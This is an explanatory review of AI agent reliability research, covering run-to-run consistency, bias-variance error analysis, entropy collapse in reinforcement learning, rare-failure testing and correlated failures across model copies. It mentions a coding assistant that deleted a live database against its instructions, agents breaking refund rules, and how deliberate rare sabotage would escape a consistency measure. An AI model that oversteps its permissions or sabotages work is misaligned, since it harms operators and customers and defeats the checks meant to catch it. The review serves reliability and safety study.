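Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much agents' behaviour varies when they repeat a task. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, involving web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users set it.

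Outcome consistency depends on the share p of runs that succeed. Each task scores

(2p − 1)²,

and the researchers average this over tasks. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. With so few runs, an agent that succeeds by coin toss scores 0.2 on average instead of the zero it deserves.

Path consistency has two scores. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs. The second compares the order of actions by counting the changes needed to turn one run's sequence into another's. If the refund agent checks identity and then the booking in one run, but reverses the two checks in another, the first score is 1 and the second is 1/3.

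Outcome consistency was low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Overall reliability, which also covers how agents handle rephrased instructions and how well their stated confidence matches their success, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the GAIA benchmark. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

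Outcome consistency is still less informative than final-state entropy because it records only success or failure. One failed run may leave a booking untouched while another cancels it. An agent that fails every run, but in five different ways, one of them disastrous, gets a perfect consistency score.

Rabanser and colleagues measure damage with a separate safety score. They multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach, then subtract the result from 1. They leave this score out of the overall average because an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most breaches were mild or moderate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breaches.

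Language models can answer a very easy question correctly once but fail to do so every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of one original and three close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The highest score was from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

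If errors are independent, a model with a single-try score of 97% will finish a job of twenty such steps without an error only 54% of the time. Models probably fail easy tasks in general less often than they fail this exam's questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The consistency score also combines repeated tries with changed questions, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to chance.

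Coding leaves more room for failure. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models attempted engineering tasks in unfamiliar software, with five runs per task. Only 26 of the 699 combinations of model and task earned full credit on all five runs.

Random sampling doesn't always make decisions vary. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, repeatedly offered models a choice between a sure amount of play money and an even chance of 20 units or nothing. They ran the models at a temperature of 1 and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched. Across repeated measurements, the switching point had a standard deviation of 0.002 units for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. (The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but these figures make it the least.)

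The researchers think newer models are more consistent because they calculate the expected value and follow it, so they make the same decision however the calculation is worded. But GPT-5.6 Sol treated almost every choice as a calculation, even when the scenario involved legal or moral limits, so a consistent choice may still be unsuitable.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

An agent that fails in the same way every time may have the wrong goal, or may have misunderstood the task. One that fails differently each time is harder to explain by any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

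error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

For code, error is measured by checking which automatic tests the agent's program passes. If the program fails a given test in a fraction q of runs, the average error is q, the squared bias is q², and the variance is q(1 − q). The error is therefore all bias for a test that fails in every run, and 90% variance for a test that fails in a tenth of runs.

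The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about risky AI behaviour. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even within a single question. When the researchers split the runs at the median length, the longer runs were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate.

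Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate test, models learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias shrank faster than variance, so the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

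Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is likely to cause something like industrial accidents, and less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence supports the claim about accidents better than the claim about goals. A model that deliberately sabotaged one run in a hundred would have an error-incoherence of 99% on the sabotaged test, because the measure can't distinguish rare sabotage from a rare accidental error. The tasks also had clear correct answers. The researchers expect that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting error will come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink.

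Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. Voting has a similar effect. The majority of five answers is right 99% of the time if the model is right 90% of the time, but only 32% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time. An agent often can't use this remedy, because it can't repeat an action such as sending a refund and average the results.

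### How training narrows the choice of tokens

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In a popular algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer gets a score called an advantage, which is positive if the answer did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse. Training then makes every token of the better answers more likely and every token of the worse ones less likely.

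Token entropy tends to fall in the process, often so far that the answers become nearly identical. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Petrenko and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the change in entropy at each position:

ΔH ∝ −E[A(a) L(a) π(a)].

Here π(a) is the probability of token a, A(a) is its advantage, and L(a) is its log-probability minus the average log-probability. Entropy falls when the tokens with positive advantage are mostly ones that were already likely.

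Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. If training raises the likely token's probability to 95%, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. If training instead raises the rare token's probability to 20%, the entropy rises to 0.72 bits.

In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain why the first case has the larger effect. Most tokens in a successful answer are likely ones, because the model writes likely tokens more often, and GRPO gives every token in the answer the same credit. They also prove that the effects would cancel on average if credit were unrelated to a token's likelihood. Collapse therefore comes from the link between likelihood and success. It also reinforces itself, because a narrower model samples fewer of the rare tokens that could widen it again.

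Details of the algorithm can speed up the collapse. Many algorithms limit how much a token's probability may change in one round, typically to 20% of its old value. A token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Petrenko and colleagues also found that common training software rounds the logarithms of probabilities so coarsely that rising tokens reach the limit too early. Correcting the rounding alone gave the best results so far on AppWorld, a test of agents that use everyday apps.

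DAPO, a 2025 algorithm, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, which helps rare tokens recover. The remedies from 2026 control entropy more directly, including one in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Remedy | How it keeps entropy up | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| REPO and ADAPO, by Petrenko and colleagues | Adjusts the credits or the limits to hold entropy near a target | Higher accuracy, and the model can still learn new tasks afterwards |
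| STARE, by Luo and colleagues | Gives extra weight to rare tokens in successful answers whenever entropy is below a target | 4% to 8% higher accuracy on two mathematics competitions than DAPO and other rivals |
| DCPO, by Li and colleagues | Reweights ordinary samples as if the model had drawn them at a higher temperature | About 20% better than GRPO on average over seven benchmarks |

Li and colleagues also tested whether the unusual samples or the reweighting prevented entropy from collapsing. Entropy stayed steady when they trained on ordinary samples reweighted as if they came from a higher temperature, but collapsed when they trained on samples that did come from a higher temperature, reweighted as if they were ordinary.

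These gains are in accuracy and in how long training stays productive. There seems to be no direct evidence that a language-model agent with more token entropy does less harm. The closest evidence is indirect and concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Taricco reports that concentrating probability on a few rewarded answers can worsen calibration. That would matter for safety because a model that has narrowed onto a wrong answer repeats it every time, so the error can't be detected from semantic entropy.

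Randomness also seems to matter more throughout training than at the end. Petrenko and colleagues found that models that kept more entropy throughout training became more accurate, while differences in entropy only in the last steps hardly affected accuracy. A developer can therefore preserve entropy during training and still lower the temperature when the model is in use.

### What a hundred test runs can miss

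If an agent fails in 0.8% of its runs, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is 0.992ⁿ. A tester who runs the agent five times therefore has only a 4% chance of seeing a failure. That chance rises to 55% with 100 runs and reaches 95% with 373. A company that runs the agent 10,000 times can expect about 80 failures.

Passing every run of a test is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 runs in a row.

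The problem is worse because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. If one in fifty of the failures above is catastrophic, a hundred test runs have a 1.6% chance of revealing a catastrophic failure, while 10,000 runs in use have an 80% chance of causing one.

Counting failures is not enough to forecast rare behaviour. With a language model, a developer can also calculate how likely it is to write a particular command without waiting for it to do so. If a harmful command has three tokens with probabilities of 1%, 10% and 10%, the model writes it on average once in 10,000 tries. But the same harm may have thousands of wordings, so the probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the probability of the harm. If the model reasons before it acts, the developer also has to average the command's probability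 over many samples of the reasoning.

Testing an agent on many different tasks is better for finding faults than repeating one task. Suppose 99 tasks in 100 are safe and the other fails in 10% of runs, for an average failure rate of 0.1%. A tester who runs 100 randomly chosen tasks once each has a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure, while one who runs a single randomly chosen task 100 times has a 1% chance. Repeated runs are more useful once a fault is known, because they show whether it happens always or only sometimes.

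### Ten thousand copies

Developers deploy many copies of the same model, so it also matters whether the copies fail together. Ten thousand copies rarely face the same task by chance, but a faulty update or a malicious email can give them all the same text. The table shows three ways that copies with an average failure rate of 0.1% might respond to a shared task.

| How failures arise | Average number of failures | Standard deviation | Chance that no copy fails | Chance that more than 100 fail |
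|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy has a 0.1% chance, independently | 10 | 3 | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| One task in 100 trips a tenth of the copies | 10 | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| One task in 1,000 trips every copy | 10 | 316 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The average is the same in every row, so an operator who cares only about total damage in the long run has no reason to prefer one. An operator with staff to repair 50 accounts a day would prefer the first row, where failures come in small, steady numbers. But the first row is the worst if a single failure would be disastrous, such as the leak of a shared password, because at least one failure is then almost certain, compared with one chance in a thousand if all the copies behave identically.

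The identical copies are also far more predictable. The list of which copies succeed has an entropy of 114 bits in the first row and 0.01 bits in the last. Low final-state entropy here accompanies the possibility that all the copies fail at once.

The split into bias and variance measures the same thing from another side. Let q be the probability that a copy fails on a given task, and p the average of q over tasks. The error-incoherence is then 1 − E[q²]/p. If copies sample independently, the correlation between the failures of two copies on the same task is

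(E[q²] − p²)/(p(1 − p)),

which for rare failures is almost exactly 1 minus the error-incoherence. In the middle row, the incoherence is 0.9 and the correlation is 0.1. Scattered errors are ones that the copies mostly don't share. If errors do scatter more in long tasks, as Hägele and colleagues found, copies that work through the same long task should fail together less often.

Using different models is another way to avoid shared failures, but it works only if the models have different weaknesses. Hägele and colleagues cite research by Kim, Goel and others suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, however, the task scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on 8 and Astra on 6. A second model from another company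 therefore still adds some protection, at least on difficult programming.

### Lower temperature, more variety or a limit on the final state

Lowering the temperature helps most when the model's most likely choice is right and harm comes from an unlucky draw. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds. If a dangerous command depends on one token with a probability of 0.1%, that probability falls to about one in a million. The chance of choosing correctly between two options rises from 90% to 99%. But if the model chooses correctly only 40% of the time, its success rate falls to 31%, and at a temperature of zero it always fails. A lower temperature also makes copies that share a task more likely to all succeed or all fail.

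Developers therefore need to know which kind of error they have before they change the temperature, and they can find out with little effort by rerunning known failures about thirty times. When they investigate an accident, they have good reason to want exactly repeatable runs, whatever temperature they use afterwards.

Variation between runs is worth keeping when bad results can be detected and undone. If an agent repairs a program correctly half the time, and automatic tests can recognise a correct repair, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding within three independent tries. An agent that behaves identically each time gains nothing from trying again. Semantic entropy and best-of-N sampling also depend on varied answers. However, a second try can't undo a refund that has gone out or an email that has reached its recipient.

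For actions like these, it is better to limit which final states the agent can bring about. If the payment system rejects any refund above the price of the ticket, the refund agent pays $40 in 95% of runs and nothing in the other 5%. The final state still has 0.29 bits of entropy, but a failure now leaves a customer waiting instead of losing the airline $360. The limit works at any temperature, even if the model tries to overpay every time.

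An agent that edits files can similarly work on a copy, in any order, and a program or a person then accepts only the changes that pass inspection. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. Withholding permission to delete would have been safer than any change to the sampling. Rabanser and colleagues also note that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten but fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

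A limit on the final state misses harm that happens along the way. An agent could send a customer's records to a stranger and still leave every account as it should be. Some tool calls therefore need their own limits, and both Rabanser and colleagues and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommend examining the whole path as well as the result. The path can still vary between runs. For example, an airline can use a fixed rule to make the agent check a customer's identity before it pays a refund. A general penalty for unpredictable paths, like the one that steadied the walking robots, would be no substitute for such limits, because an agent could satisfy it by making the same wrong refund every time.
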